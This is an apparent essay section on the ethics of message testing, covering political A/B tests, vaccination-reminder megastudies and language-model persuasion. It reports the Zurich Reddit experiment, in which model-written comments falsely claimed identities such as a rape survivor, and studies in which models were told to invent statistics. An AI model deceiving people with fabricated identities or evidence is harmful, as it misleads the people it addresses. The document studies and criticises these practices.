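A common objection to campaign testing is that it turns candidates into panderers, but whether this is fair depends on what the campaign tests. Suppose a candidate for mayor wants to build a tram line. If she compares "a tram every six minutes" with "less traffic on Main Street", she tests the wording of a position she already holds. If she compares an ad about the tram with an ad about parking, she tests which of her positions to talk about. If she compares "build the tram" with "scrap the tram" and adopts the winner, the test has chosen her position.

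The documented tests mostly compare wording and topics. Splinter's *How presidential campaigns are building the perfect website* describes how Bernie Sanders's campaign tested eight headlines on a wide range of topics on its opening page. This is no reason to suspect that he would have abandoned the causes that lost. But choosing topics by testing can mislead voters even if every ad is true. If a mayoral candidate plans to build a tram but her ads about parking test best every week, voters may not hear about the tram until she builds it. Flu shot reminders that never mention the sore arm can also be true but misleading.

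When a candidate does choose her position from test results, one can reply that democracy is supposed to make politicians responsive. If she drops the tram because voters don't want it, tells them so and then doesn't build it, they have little to complain about. Pandering becomes deceptive when she presents the new position as a lifelong conviction or plans to abandon it after the election. Gorin's candidate, who follows polls to win power for an unannounced purpose, is deceptive in this way, and hiding that purpose would be just as wrong if she had guessed the popular positions without polls.

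Campaigns may also be able to persuade without changing their positions. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* claims that the best 10 percent of ads are persuasive whatever the topic, so candidates needn't retreat to safe topics. But Swayable sells the tests, and the top scores partly reflect chance. The claim is also about topics, so it doesn't show that a candidate never gains by changing positions.

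### Different messages for different groups

A campaign can also test messages separately on each group of voters and send each group the message that tested best with it. The mayoral candidate might then talk to bus passengers about the tram and to shopkeepers about parking. Critics fear that no voter would know what she stands for.

Telling voters about the policies that affect them is ordinary politics, and it gives them relevant reasons. A candidate who promises passengers a tram and promises shopkeepers that there will be no tram is lying to at least one group, whether or not she tested the messages. Cases between these two are harder, such as when she tells shopkeepers about parking but not about the year of construction outside their doors. Shopkeepers cannot detect that omission from the ad, and journalists or opponents can detect it only if they see what she told everyone else.

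Defenders often say that targeting works less well than people imagine. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that personalization adds little and that facts and evidence persuade, "just as we'd hope". He also thinks that treating persuasion as manipulation denies the legitimacy of campaigning and belittles voters who change their minds. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personal information helped only slightly, support his claim about personalization. Pacific Standard's *Obama’s Not-So-Big Data* reports that one widely used voter file, when checked against survey answers, identified race correctly for 90 percent of white voters but only 68 percent of Black voters, and religion for only 38 percent of Catholics.

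These findings give less reason to fear that a campaign knows each voter's weak spot, but they don't resolve the complaint about secrecy. Even when a campaign targets its messages badly, it can tell some people things it wouldn't want others to hear.

### Testing people without asking them

The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2012) said of the Obama and Romney campaigns, "It's a high-tech political experiment, and you're the guinea pig." Respondents in Swayable's trials knew they were answering a survey, whereas probably few people on the 2012 mailing list realized that the subject line they received depended on a random draw, though they had asked for emails. Matias and colleagues point out that academic researchers in the US must follow federal rules on research with human subjects, but headline writers do not need approval from an ethics committee.

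The usual defense of testing messages without consent is that a sender may send either of two acceptable messages to everybody without asking, so sending each to half the audience wrongs nobody. Neither half is treated worse than it could properly have been without the test, though many people dislike being experimented on. The defense fails if one of the messages is unacceptable. A clinic that tests a text shaming its patients against one listing its opening hours can't use this defense, and the patients who got the shaming text were mistreated so that the clinic could find out it was worse. The defense also doesn't cover the data. A person who agreed to receive emails hasn't thereby agreed to let the campaign record everything she opens and use it to decide how much money to ask for.

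Whether people consented to an experiment does not determine whether the winning message is manipulative. The page that won the 2007 test would have been the same if every visitor had signed a consent form.

### Designs that trick people

A test in the 2012 campaign also selected a misleading message. The campaign wanted donors to store their payment details so that they could give again quickly. The page first read "Save your payment details now to make the process quicker next time". When the team changed this to "Now save your payment information", 20 to 30 percent more donors saved their details. Econsultancy attributed the increase to people mistaking this optional step for the next step in donating.

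If that explanation is right, the new wording worked by removing the reason and creating a false belief. It would be manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, whoever wrote it. On the mixed account, it is manipulative because the false belief made it win. On Klenk's account, the team manipulated donors by choosing the wording only for its yield. The new wording may also have done better because it was shorter. Testing a version such as "Save your payment information (optional)" would have shown how much of the gain came from the misunderstanding.

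US consumer law focuses mainly on whether a practice misleads people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, even if the company didn't intend this. The FTC staff report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2022) discusses A/B testing as a way for companies to refine deceptive designs. It doesn't object to testing as such, but advises companies to check how a design affects customers' understanding of the terms, as well as sales and clicks.

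The FTC's complaint against Credit Karma, a personal finance company, shows how test results can be used as evidence against the company that ran the test. Credit Karma told people that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards and loans. According to the complaint, its A/B tests had shown that more people clicked on "pre-approved" than on a claim that their odds were excellent. For many of the offers, almost a third of applicants were turned down. In 2022 Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million, and the settlement requires it to keep records of its tests. The offers were deceptive because the claim was false, and the tests helped show that the company knew the claim drew more clicks.

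The FTC regulates commerce, so a campaign's appeals for votes or donations generally fall outside its authority. The Obama team's payment wording would have been a natural case for the FTC if a shop had used it.

### The EU's rules on political advertising

The EU regulates how political ads are targeted and what viewers can learn about them. Its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, adopted in 2024, has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Political ads must carry a label and a notice showing who paid, how much, and whether the sponsor used targeting. Online, a sponsor may use personal data to target a political ad only if the person supplied the data and gave separate, explicit consent to that use. The regulation bans profiling based on especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's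 annual turnover.

These rules address the complaint about sending different messages to different groups more than they address testing. A simple A/B test assigns versions at random and needs no personal data to do so, so the limits on targeting barely affect it. The regulation also exempts newsletters to a party's members and subscribers, provided the party doesn't use personal data to choose among them. A European party could probably test "Hey" against another subject line on its own list, but it would risk losing that exemption if it based the amount it requested on each person's past donations, as the Obama team did.

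Some platforms went further than the regulation requires. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules applied, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in July 2025 that it would do the same from early October. Both said that the rules were too hard to apply and left too much legal uncertainty. Campaigns lost two of the largest places to buy ads in the EU and test them on real users. Politicians can still post there without paying, but the platform's ranking system determines how many people see each post, and such systems typically favor whatever holds users' attention. The regulation may therefore have replaced some of campaigns' own tests, which at least measured support for a candidate, with selection for attention, a metric closer to Upworthy's clicks.

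## Pretesting of public health messages

Unlike political campaigns, which test messages to win votes and donations, health agencies test them to reduce illness. Their pretesting is therefore the hardest case for the view that choosing a message for its effect is inherently manipulative. Anyone who holds this view has to condemn a tested flu reminder along with a tested fundraising email, or explain how they differ.

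### From focus groups to behavioral trials

The US National Cancer Institute's *Making Health Communication Programs Work*, a handbook for people who plan health campaigns, describes two rounds of testing. Planners first take rough ideas to focus groups or interviews. A campaign for teenagers might test the idea that smoking harms your appearance against the idea that cigarette advertisers lie when they link smoking with attractiveness. Participants rank the ideas from most to least compelling and explain their rankings. Planners then show people a draft of the leaflet or commercial. They might interview shoppers in a mall, hand out questionnaires or play the commercial to a theater audience to find out whether people understand the draft, feel that it is meant for them and find any of it offensive. Experts on the illness check the facts, a step the Institute tells planners never to skip.

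The Institute also advises asking how much people like the material, since research has linked liking with later success. Some researchers instead ask people to rate how convincing a message is, a measure called perceived effectiveness. Both methods record opinions of a message rather than its effect on behavior. The Institute calls pretesting "indicative, not predictive" and warns that people discussing cancer or AIDS may sound unusually rational and hide their real fears.

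A focus group can show that people don't understand a text, but not which of two clear texts will bring in more patients. Measuring behavior takes a trial, usually a large one. *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* (Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) compared two flu texts in groups of about 3,400 patients, which gave it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3.2 percentage points.

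### The vaccination megastudies

A megastudy is a trial that compares many messages at once, in the same population and on the same outcome. Katherine Milkman of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues ran the three in the table. The gains are percentage-point differences from people who got no such texts.

| Trial | People | Messages | Average gain | Gain from the best message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
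| Flu shots at two health systems, 2020–21 | 74,811 | 19 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Flu shots at Walmart pharmacies, 2020 | 689,693 | 22 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| COVID-19 boosters at CVS pharmacies, 2022 | 3,662,548 | 8 | 1.05 | 1.2 |

The results in the first row come from *A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered through Text Messages* (2022), which covers the whole flu season. In an earlier analysis of 47,306 patients through December 2020, 42 percent of patients who received no text got a flu shot, and the best text raised that rate by 4.6 points. The researchers suspected that luck had inflated this gain, the largest of 19, and put the true gain at about 2.8 points. They also couldn't rule out that all 19 texts worked equally well. *A 680,000-person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies* reports the best text's gain at Walmart after a similar correction.

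Before the Walmart trial began, according to *A guide to megastudies*, the researchers invited about 100 behavioral scientists to propose designs, received more than 30 and accepted nine, partly by forecasting which would have the most impact. The nine designs produced 22 sets of texts, all of which did better than no text. Quartz's *text messages can nudge people to get covid vaccines* reproduces the wording of the winning set. The first text told patients that it was flu season and that they could get a shot at Walmart. The second, sent three days later, read, "A flu shot is waiting for you at Walmart." Neither experts nor laypeople had predicted that this set would win.

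The CVS trial suggests that the choice of words matters much less than sending a reminder at all. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) put the phrase "waiting for you" in every message and varied the rest, as reported in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*. The best text suggested a day, time and pharmacy based on the patient's last vaccination there. The weakest, which added a link to facts about boosters and a pharmacist's phone number, still increased vaccination about four-fifths as much as the best. It did worse than the plain reminder, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A sender who always chose the top-scoring text would have dropped the only one that gave patients someone to ask.

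### Why "reserved for you" did well

In the health systems trial, three of the five best texts described the vaccine as "reserved for you". The Behavior Change for Good Initiative (2021), the University of Pennsylvania research group behind these trials, recommended the phrase for COVID-19 vaccination. It explained that people feel a reserved vaccine already belongs to them, so giving it up feels like a loss. Buttenheim and colleagues, who wrote one of the three texts, wanted their text to create that sense of ownership, make vaccination look like the expected action and draw on the norm of returning favors.

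None of these effects gives a patient a reason to get vaccinated. The shot protects her equally well whether or not she thinks of it as hers. If the clinic has plenty of doses and she can come back next week, she loses nothing by passing up this one, so a feeling of loss would be mistaken. On Noggle's account, a sender who knows this and uses the phrase to make her feel that loss is manipulating her.

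But the CI Global lists two further explanations: patients may take the text as a recommendation from their health care provider, or as a sign that getting the shot will be easy. Both are relevant to a patient's decision about the shot. A patient who has been putting off her flu shot because she expects a long wait learns something useful if the clinic really has a dose ready.

Buttenheim and colleagues compared a message telling patients that a flu shot "has been reserved for you" with a plainer one saying that flu shots "will be available" at the next day's appointment. The only other difference was a label reading "your flu dose" on the photograph of the vial. Of the patients who read "reserved", 34.6 percent got the shot, against 33.2 percent of those who read "available" and 31.3 percent of those who got no message. The 1.4-point gap between the two wordings could be due to chance, since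 the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 1 point to an increase of nearly 4 from the "reserved" wording.

Even if "reserved" had clearly done best, the result would not have shown why. Patients in that group were more likely to text back "Y" (31.5 percent against 26.5), and those who did were far more likely to get vaccinated. The researchers conclude that the phrase worked by prompting more people to reply yes. But people who already intend to get a shot are also more likely to reply yes, and the replies don't show whether patients felt ownership, heard a recommendation or expected less trouble. A better test would add one text with an explicit recommendation and another explaining how quick the shot would be. If either did as well as "reserved", messages would not need to appeal to ownership.

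"Reserved" is also a factual claim, and it is true if the clinic sets a dose aside for each patient with an appointment. If the clinic only has doses in the refrigerator, the text could be manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition because it misrepresents information. A clinic can fix this by reserving the doses, though that would not answer the complaint about ownership.

### Health messages from language models

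Behavioral scientists wrote the messages in all these trials. A language model could draft hundreds more, and researchers have begun to compare such drafts with official ones. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since updated to cover studies up to October 2025, describes several studies of health messages written by models. Karinshak and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write appeals for COVID-19 vaccination and compared them with official messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4 to write messages about the HPV vaccine, including its side effects and stigma. Calle and colleagues examined whether models can write texts for people quitting smoking that meet clinical standards.

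Noels and colleagues conclude that language models have often matched or outdone human persuaders across politics, marketing, health and other fields. They also distinguish measures of behavior from proxies such as perceived effectiveness, which matters especially for health. If readers rate a model's vaccine appeal above the official one, that doesn't show that the appeal is accurate or that more of them will get vaccinated. A fair comparison would put both messages through the same expert review and then count how many people get vaccinated after seeing each.

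Accuracy is a particular worry because invented evidence may persuade. In a study described in the survey, Timm and colleagues told language models to make up plausible statistics and use them in personalized debates. The models shifted opinions more than ordinary human arguments did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fabrication, since the models also personalized their arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no gain in persuasion when they told a model to fabricate. But a clinic can't assume that testing messages for persuasive effect will remove false statistics. An expert can read 22 texts before a trial, but not a separate text for each of three million patients, so a clinic that wants personalized messages would have to check the components the model assembles them from, or let it choose only among approved texts.

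### Whether a good aim excuses the method

Testing can bring large benefits even when the gain per person is small. The CVS texts went to about 3.2 million people, so an average gain of 1.05 percentage points means roughly 33,000 extra boosters within 30 days. If the 1.4-point advantage of "reserved" over "available" is real, a health system that texted a million patients would vaccinate 14,000 more of them by choosing that word. Someone could therefore think the "reserved" wording is mildly manipulative but justified.

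For Klenk, wanting a good outcome isn't enough to avoid manipulation, so a health agency that cares deeply about its patients still manipulates them if it would send any text that worked. Vetting the messages first may not be enough if the agency picks "reserved for you" because it makes people feel they own the dose, since that motive has nothing to do with revealing reasons to them. On this account, the agency isn't manipulating patients if it keeps the phrase because it tells them that a dose will be ready.

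Klenk's exception for settings whose norms don't call for persuasion hardly applies in medicine, because informed consent requires doctors to help patients understand their choices. Good aims are also easy to claim. A campaign manager may sincerely believe her candidate will save lives, and a health agency can be mistaken about what is good for people. The National Cancer Institute notes that accurate health advice may be out of date a year later.

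A stronger defense appeals to the patients' own aims. According to Wharton's announcement, *Text Messages with “Reserved for You” Messaging Boosted Flu Vaccine Rates*, the Walmart patients had agreed to receive texts and had gotten a flu shot there the previous season. Milkman told Quartz that the messages were for people who aren't highly motivated, and she doesn't claim that the messages overcome hesitancy. Most of these patients would probably endorse getting the shot, so by Tarsney's standard a reminder moves them toward their own considered choice. The health systems trial also left out patients with a recorded allergy or bad reaction to the vaccine, who would have had good reason to ignore the text.

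This defense applies better to reminders than to the word "reserved". Among Buttenheim's patients who had gotten a flu shot the year before, the two wordings did almost equally well, at 54.8 and 54.7 percent. Among those who hadn't, "reserved" reached 20.7 percent and "available" 18.6. The difference could be chance, but if it is real, "reserved" works on the people whose own aims are least clear. Consent also varies between programs. *Know Thy Patient, Know Thy Nudge* contrasts the Walmart trial with a Danish one that sent people flu messages unless they opted out. Someone who never asked for reminders may still welcome one, but the sender has less evidence of that.

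### Testing for comprehension and testing for compliance

A clinic could test a vaccine reminder by showing the text to 20 patients and asking them when the clinic closes, whether they need an appointment and who shouldn't get the vaccine. Or it could send the text to 2,000 patients and count how many come in. A patient who understands the text perfectly and decides to stay home counts as a success in the first test and a failure in the second.

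Tests of comprehension and tests of persuasion often favor the same message. The Food and Drug Administration once built a food safety brochure around the slogan "Keep hot foods hot, keep cold foods cold." Pretesting showed that people with low literacy did not know what it asked them to do or which foods it meant. A clearer slogan would help them understand the advice and follow it.

But the National Cancer Institute mixes the two aims in ways that affect what people learn. For readers with low literacy, it tells planners to ask which facts will "predispose and enable the reader to take the desired action" and to leave out others. Keeping such texts short makes sense because these readers struggle to read. But the Institute also lists uncertainties in the research among the details that a clear message can leave out. When it ran focus groups on cancer risk, participants wanted to hear both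 what scientists know and what they don't.

Its advice on drawbacks raises a similar problem. It reports research finding that messages work best when they mention drawbacks only to audiences that don't already favor the action. A clinic that followed this advice would mention the sore arm to skeptical patients but not to willing ones, although it is equally relevant to both. Breakey's objection to leaving out inconvenient facts applies if the clinic fears that willing patients would make too much of the sore arm. A comprehension test could catch the omission, but only if it included a question about what side effects to expect.

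Asking people what they like doesn't guarantee an informative message either. The Institute tested ten messages about mammograms with separate groups of African American, American Indian, Asian, white and Latina women. Participants disliked appeals to fear, found messages that told them what to think offensive, and responded better to explanation and encouragement. But they also disliked references to age, which is one of the main risk factors for breast cancer. An agency that followed their preferences would have dropped a fact that helps a woman decide whether she needs a mammogram.

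### The risk in an untested message

Agencies that don't test their messages can mislead people even when they mean well. Patients who read one lung cancer booklet recalled an average of two of its 12 ideas, and half the patients recalled none. Readers of a brochure about AIDS research studies were moved and grateful, but almost everyone thought its purpose was to offer hope and comfort, and nobody realized it was meant to encourage them to consider taking part in the studies. The planners rewrote it to be more direct. A chapter from the CDC, the federal public health agency, recommends pretesting partly as a "disaster check".

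On Klenk's account, comprehension testing is close to what a careful influencer should do, because a writer who wants readers to see their reasons has to find out whether they can follow the text. This argument doesn't extend to choosing between two texts that patients understand equally well. For that choice, the agency needs to argue that attendance matters as well as understanding, and that neither text gets its result by pressure or a false impression.

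Trials with behavioral outcomes can also show that a sensible-sounding program doesn't work. In 2021 the White House arranged free rides to vaccination sites with Uber and Lyft, and according to Milkman and colleagues, nobody evaluated the program. When they tested a similar offer at CVS, a text offering free rides worked no better than a plain reminder, though both laypeople and behavioral scientists had predicted it would outperform the other texts. Without a trial, an agency could keep paying for rides instead of something that works.

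A trial can also show that a message works better for some groups than for others. Among white patients in Buttenheim's study, 36.2 percent of those who read "reserved" got the flu shot, compared with 31.2 percent of those who got no message. Among Black patients, the figures were 30.4 and 32.4 percent. The drop among Black patients could be chance, but an exploratory analysis found a statistically significant difference between the two groups' responses to the message. Neither a focus group that understood every word nor the average gain that made "reserved for you" a recommended phrase would have revealed this difference.

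## Human message testing compared with machine optimization

Staff can vet the 22 flu texts in a trial, but not every reply that a chatbot composes while it talks with a million patients. So someone might accept the clinic's tested text and still object to the chatbot, provided that the two differ in kind, meaning that the chatbot has some feature that changes the verdict and that no amount of human testing could have. If the chatbot only does more of what human testers already do, the two deserve the same verdict.

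### Language models against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, talked with a person or a language model that argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a language model about a nonpolitical topic. The researchers instructed the persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to use the fact-heavy strategy that worked best in the 2025 *Science* study.

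The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 members of an online panel and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. The best persuader among them could win £1,000. The table gives the effects in points of agreement, compared with the control group.

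| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then invited the debaters to try again, and 43 did. In two four-hour sessions they practiced against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, saw how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Estimated separately for each experiment, the AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the experiments.)

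The AI kept its lead over the debaters after they were coached, but lost it when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, and their sense of being understood fell by about 7.

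The same pattern held among people. Human persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and after controlling for the number of claims, there was no detectable difference in persuasiveness between people and the AI. This supports the view that human and machine persuasion differ in degree. The AI seems to persuade much as a debater does, but with more material in the same time.

That conclusion needs qualification. The restriction equalized the length and speed of each message but not the number of messages. Conversations with the slowed AI lasted 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. Equal effects also don't prove that people were responding to the same things in both cases. The experiment may also exaggerate the gap in speed, because the debaters could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared paragraphs would reply faster.

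The contest also compares persuaders rather than ways of choosing messages. The researchers don't describe selecting the AI's replies for effect during these conversations, as a reward model did when it picked the best of 20 drafts. Participants also judged accuracy poorly, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether they felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

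A fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Neither gain was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Among people the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI still had an effect on opinions, but it had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

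### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A University of Zurich team tested machine selection on people who had not signed up for a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view shifts awards the commenter a "delta", so deltas serve as a measure of persuasion.

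The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

1. Software set aside posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. It assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received a guess at the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, the writer was a version of GPT-4o trained on earlier comments that had won deltas.
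3. The models drafted 16 replies to the post.
4. Another language model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament.
5. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The team reported that 18 percent of the personalized comments won a delta, compared with 17 percent of the generic ones, 9 percent of those from the specially trained model, and 3 percent of human replies. The team estimated that the personalized comments did better than 98 percent of the forum's most successful regular commenters.

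These figures come from a summary of a study that the team later decided not to publish. The team commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because it dropped those that were later deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the reported rates are too high. The experiment also can't show what the tournament contributed, because the replies in all three conditions went through it.

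Many of the comments, all written by a language model, also included false claims about who was writing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments from accounts that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes 1,532 of the comments, which moderators released with Reddit's permission. In 43 percent of them, the model falsely claimed a personal, professional or social identity.

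Jaidka and Ahmed also found appeals to personal experience in 65 percent of the comments and to outside sources in 75 percent. Earlier studies had found far lower rates in human replies on the forum, although those replies came from different threads. They report cues that encourage mental shortcuts, such as a vivid case offered as proof that something is common, which appeared in 44 percent. A language model labeled the comments, and two people checked a sample of its labels for these cues. The released archive doesn't include the 15 losing drafts for each post, so nobody can tell whether the tournament favored invented biographies or the models would have written as many without it.

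The forum's moderators had not agreed to the experiment, and Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they described it as "psychological manipulation". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They also said that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important enough to justify it and that they had reviewed every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but thought the risks were minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results.

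404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the ethics committee had given the team nonbinding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The team also falsely told the model, in its instructions for guessing users' traits, that the users had given informed consent.

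Most of these objections would apply equally to a person. Someone who read a stranger's last 100 comments to decide how to approach them, then typed the same false biography by hand, would have deceived that stranger just as much. On any message-based account that counts deception as manipulation, the 43 percent of comments that were deceptive are manipulative whether or not a tournament selected them. The rest of the comments are a better test of whether machine selection matters, but the published objections hardly mention them.

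### Five points of comparison

The table compares ordinary message testing with the Zurich procedure and with the AI in the contest against debaters.

| | Human message testing | Zurich experiment | AI against debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants | 22 flu texts, or 24 versions of a web page | 16 drafts for each post | No selection among drafts described |
| Feedback | Recipients' behavior, over days or a whole flu season | A model's judgment, before posting | None on its effect during the conversation |
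| Tailoring | Usually to groups, if at all | To one person's inferred traits | To what the person has just said |
| Human reader | Yes | Yes, to check for harm | No, since replies took under a second |
| Known reason for success | Rarely | No | Linked to the number of claims |

The Zurich team's machine procedure differed from human message testing by starting a new search for every post, not by comparing more variants. It compared 16 drafts per post, fewer than the 22 texts in the Walmart trial, and the expected gain grows slowly as candidates are added. The Walmart trial used its 22 texts for almost 700,000 people, while the Zurich procedure would have produced about 17,000 drafts for 1,061 posts.

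Machine feedback is faster mostly because it comes from a stand-in for the audience, as a reward model's score does. The language model that judged the Zurich drafts could only predict what would persuade. Faster feedback isn't always more useful, but the only Zurich condition in which the writing model had learned from real deltas won half as many deltas as the others. That model may also have written less well.

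Machines do have the advantage of gathering feedback from more people. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that encourages patients to exercise, checks in with each of them as often as works best, and adjusts its messages based on what it learns from all its other patients. A nurse learns in the same way, though from fewer patients, through her own work and what colleagues tell her.

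The evidence on tailoring to one person is mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), people debated either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 did clearly better than the human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent. Without that information it did somewhat better, but the difference could easily have been chance. In the Zurich results, by contrast, personalized comments won hardly more deltas than generic ones. Canvassers also tailor what they say to what they see and hear at the door. The Zurich profiles drew on remarks that people had written for other readers and purposes, which raises a serious privacy objection, but a human investigator could have read the same remarks.

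The most promising candidate for a difference in kind is a human reader. Someone at the clinic reads the winning text before it goes out and can refuse to send it, whereas nobody read the AI's replies to the debaters' audience before the audience did. But people can read a message without endorsing it. The Zurich team says it reviewed every comment, yet it let through the one in which the AI posed as a rape survivor. Campaign staff can approve a line because they know it is misleading. A developer can also limit a chatbot to approved material, so the lack of a reader is a choice about how to run the system. It becomes hard to avoid only when the system writes more than its staff can read.

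It is no harder to explain why a machine-optimized message works than why a human-tested one does. The researchers who tested the phrase "reserved for you" couldn't say why it did well. Hackenburg and colleagues could count the claims in thousands of transcripts, but they still don't know whether each claim persuades a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or whether people take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

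### Continuous nudging and influence on whole populations

The legal scholar Karen Yeung argues for a difference in kind that none of the five points captures alone. A nudge, as popularized by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, predictably changes people's behavior without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives, as when a cafeteria puts the salad in front of the lasagne. In *'Hypernudge'*, Yeung calls such nudges static and describes nudges based on large-scale data analysis as "networked, continuously updated, dynamic and pervasive". She criticizes these data-driven nudges from a liberal standpoint concerned with individual rights.

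Adapting messages to each person might matter because it makes them harder to scrutinize. Diners in a cafeteria can see where the salad is, compare notes and complain to the manager. If the counter were rearranged for each diner every day, based on what had influenced that diner's choices the day before, there would be no single layout for anyone to complain about. Similarly, if a clinic's reminders changed for each patient after every reply, patients would have no common message to complain about, and an inspector could read any one message and find nothing wrong with it.

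Such a system is only a series of ordinary nudges, but a series can be manipulative even when its parts aren't. In Cohen's example, Daphne moves Gabby from one option to another in steps that are each fair. Daphne is a person, though, and a patient salesman who kept good notes could do for one customer what Yeung describes, so continuous adjustment is possible without machines. The salesman couldn't do it for a million customers at once.

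Benn and Lazar (2021) argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that the problem lies in scale. They define automated influence as the use of AI to collect, integrate and analyze people's data in order to deliver targeted interventions that shape their behavior. They consider objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and distinguish two versions of each. An interactional objection is that one party wrongs another, while a structural objection concerns how the practice as a whole affects a society, including who holds power. They find the structural version more convincing in all three cases and argue that the real problem is a crisis of legitimacy.

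Suppose a handful of companies send only true and relevant messages, but together these messages determine which true and relevant things most people hear about vaccines, taxes and candidates. No one could point to a message that manipulated them, but they could still ask who gave these companies that much influence and how anyone could take it away. This objection is compatible with the identical-message objection because it doesn't say that any text is manipulative. It also doesn't depend on the companies choosing messages for effect, since they would have much the same power if their staff picked messages by taste.

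The argument from scale describes a different problem, but it gives no reason to think that the same message would be manipulative if a machine selected it but not if a person did.

### McKenna on quantity and control

Robin McKenna reaches a similar position. His draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?* compares AI with earlier means of mass persuasion such as radio and television. He thinks persuading people is inherently difficult because they are alert to signs of untrustworthiness, and he doubts that AI will ever be much better at it than humans. He thinks we should worry about how much persuasive material AI can produce and who controls it.

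He deliberately considers a favorable case, in which AI offers genuine reasons for conclusions that its operators accept. He sees nothing irrational in someone who hears a chatbot's good arguments against a tax and becomes less confident that it should rise, just as he sees nothing irrational in the response of viewers of the factory farming video. She may have to trust the chatbot's figures, but people also make mistakes and lie, so this is an objection only if AI is less reliable than the human sources she would otherwise use.

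McKenna also considers the argument that a human persuader has something at stake that a machine doesn't. People who argue for a claim either believe it or have to look as if they do, whereas a language model will argue for or against eating meat on request. He compares the model to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money and had a reputation as arguers for hire. But having a stake also tempts people to lie, so its absence doesn't make an argument worse.

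The comparison matters because few people can think up every argument on an issue, so they rely on others to supply a representative selection in what he calls the marketplace of arguments. Producing arguments takes people time, which limits how many any one side can supply. AI saves most of that time, but only a few companies can build the most capable models. Those companies could fill the market with arguments for their preferred conclusions, even with good intentions.

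The contest with the debaters weakens one of McKenna's premises, because the AI was clearly more persuasive than experts, at least in text conversations between strangers. But the AI's advantage came from the quantity of its material, which fits his emphasis, and his concern about control doesn't require AI to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues share that concern, noting that companies could sway contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also note that cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with richer rivals.

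### What audiences may reasonably expect

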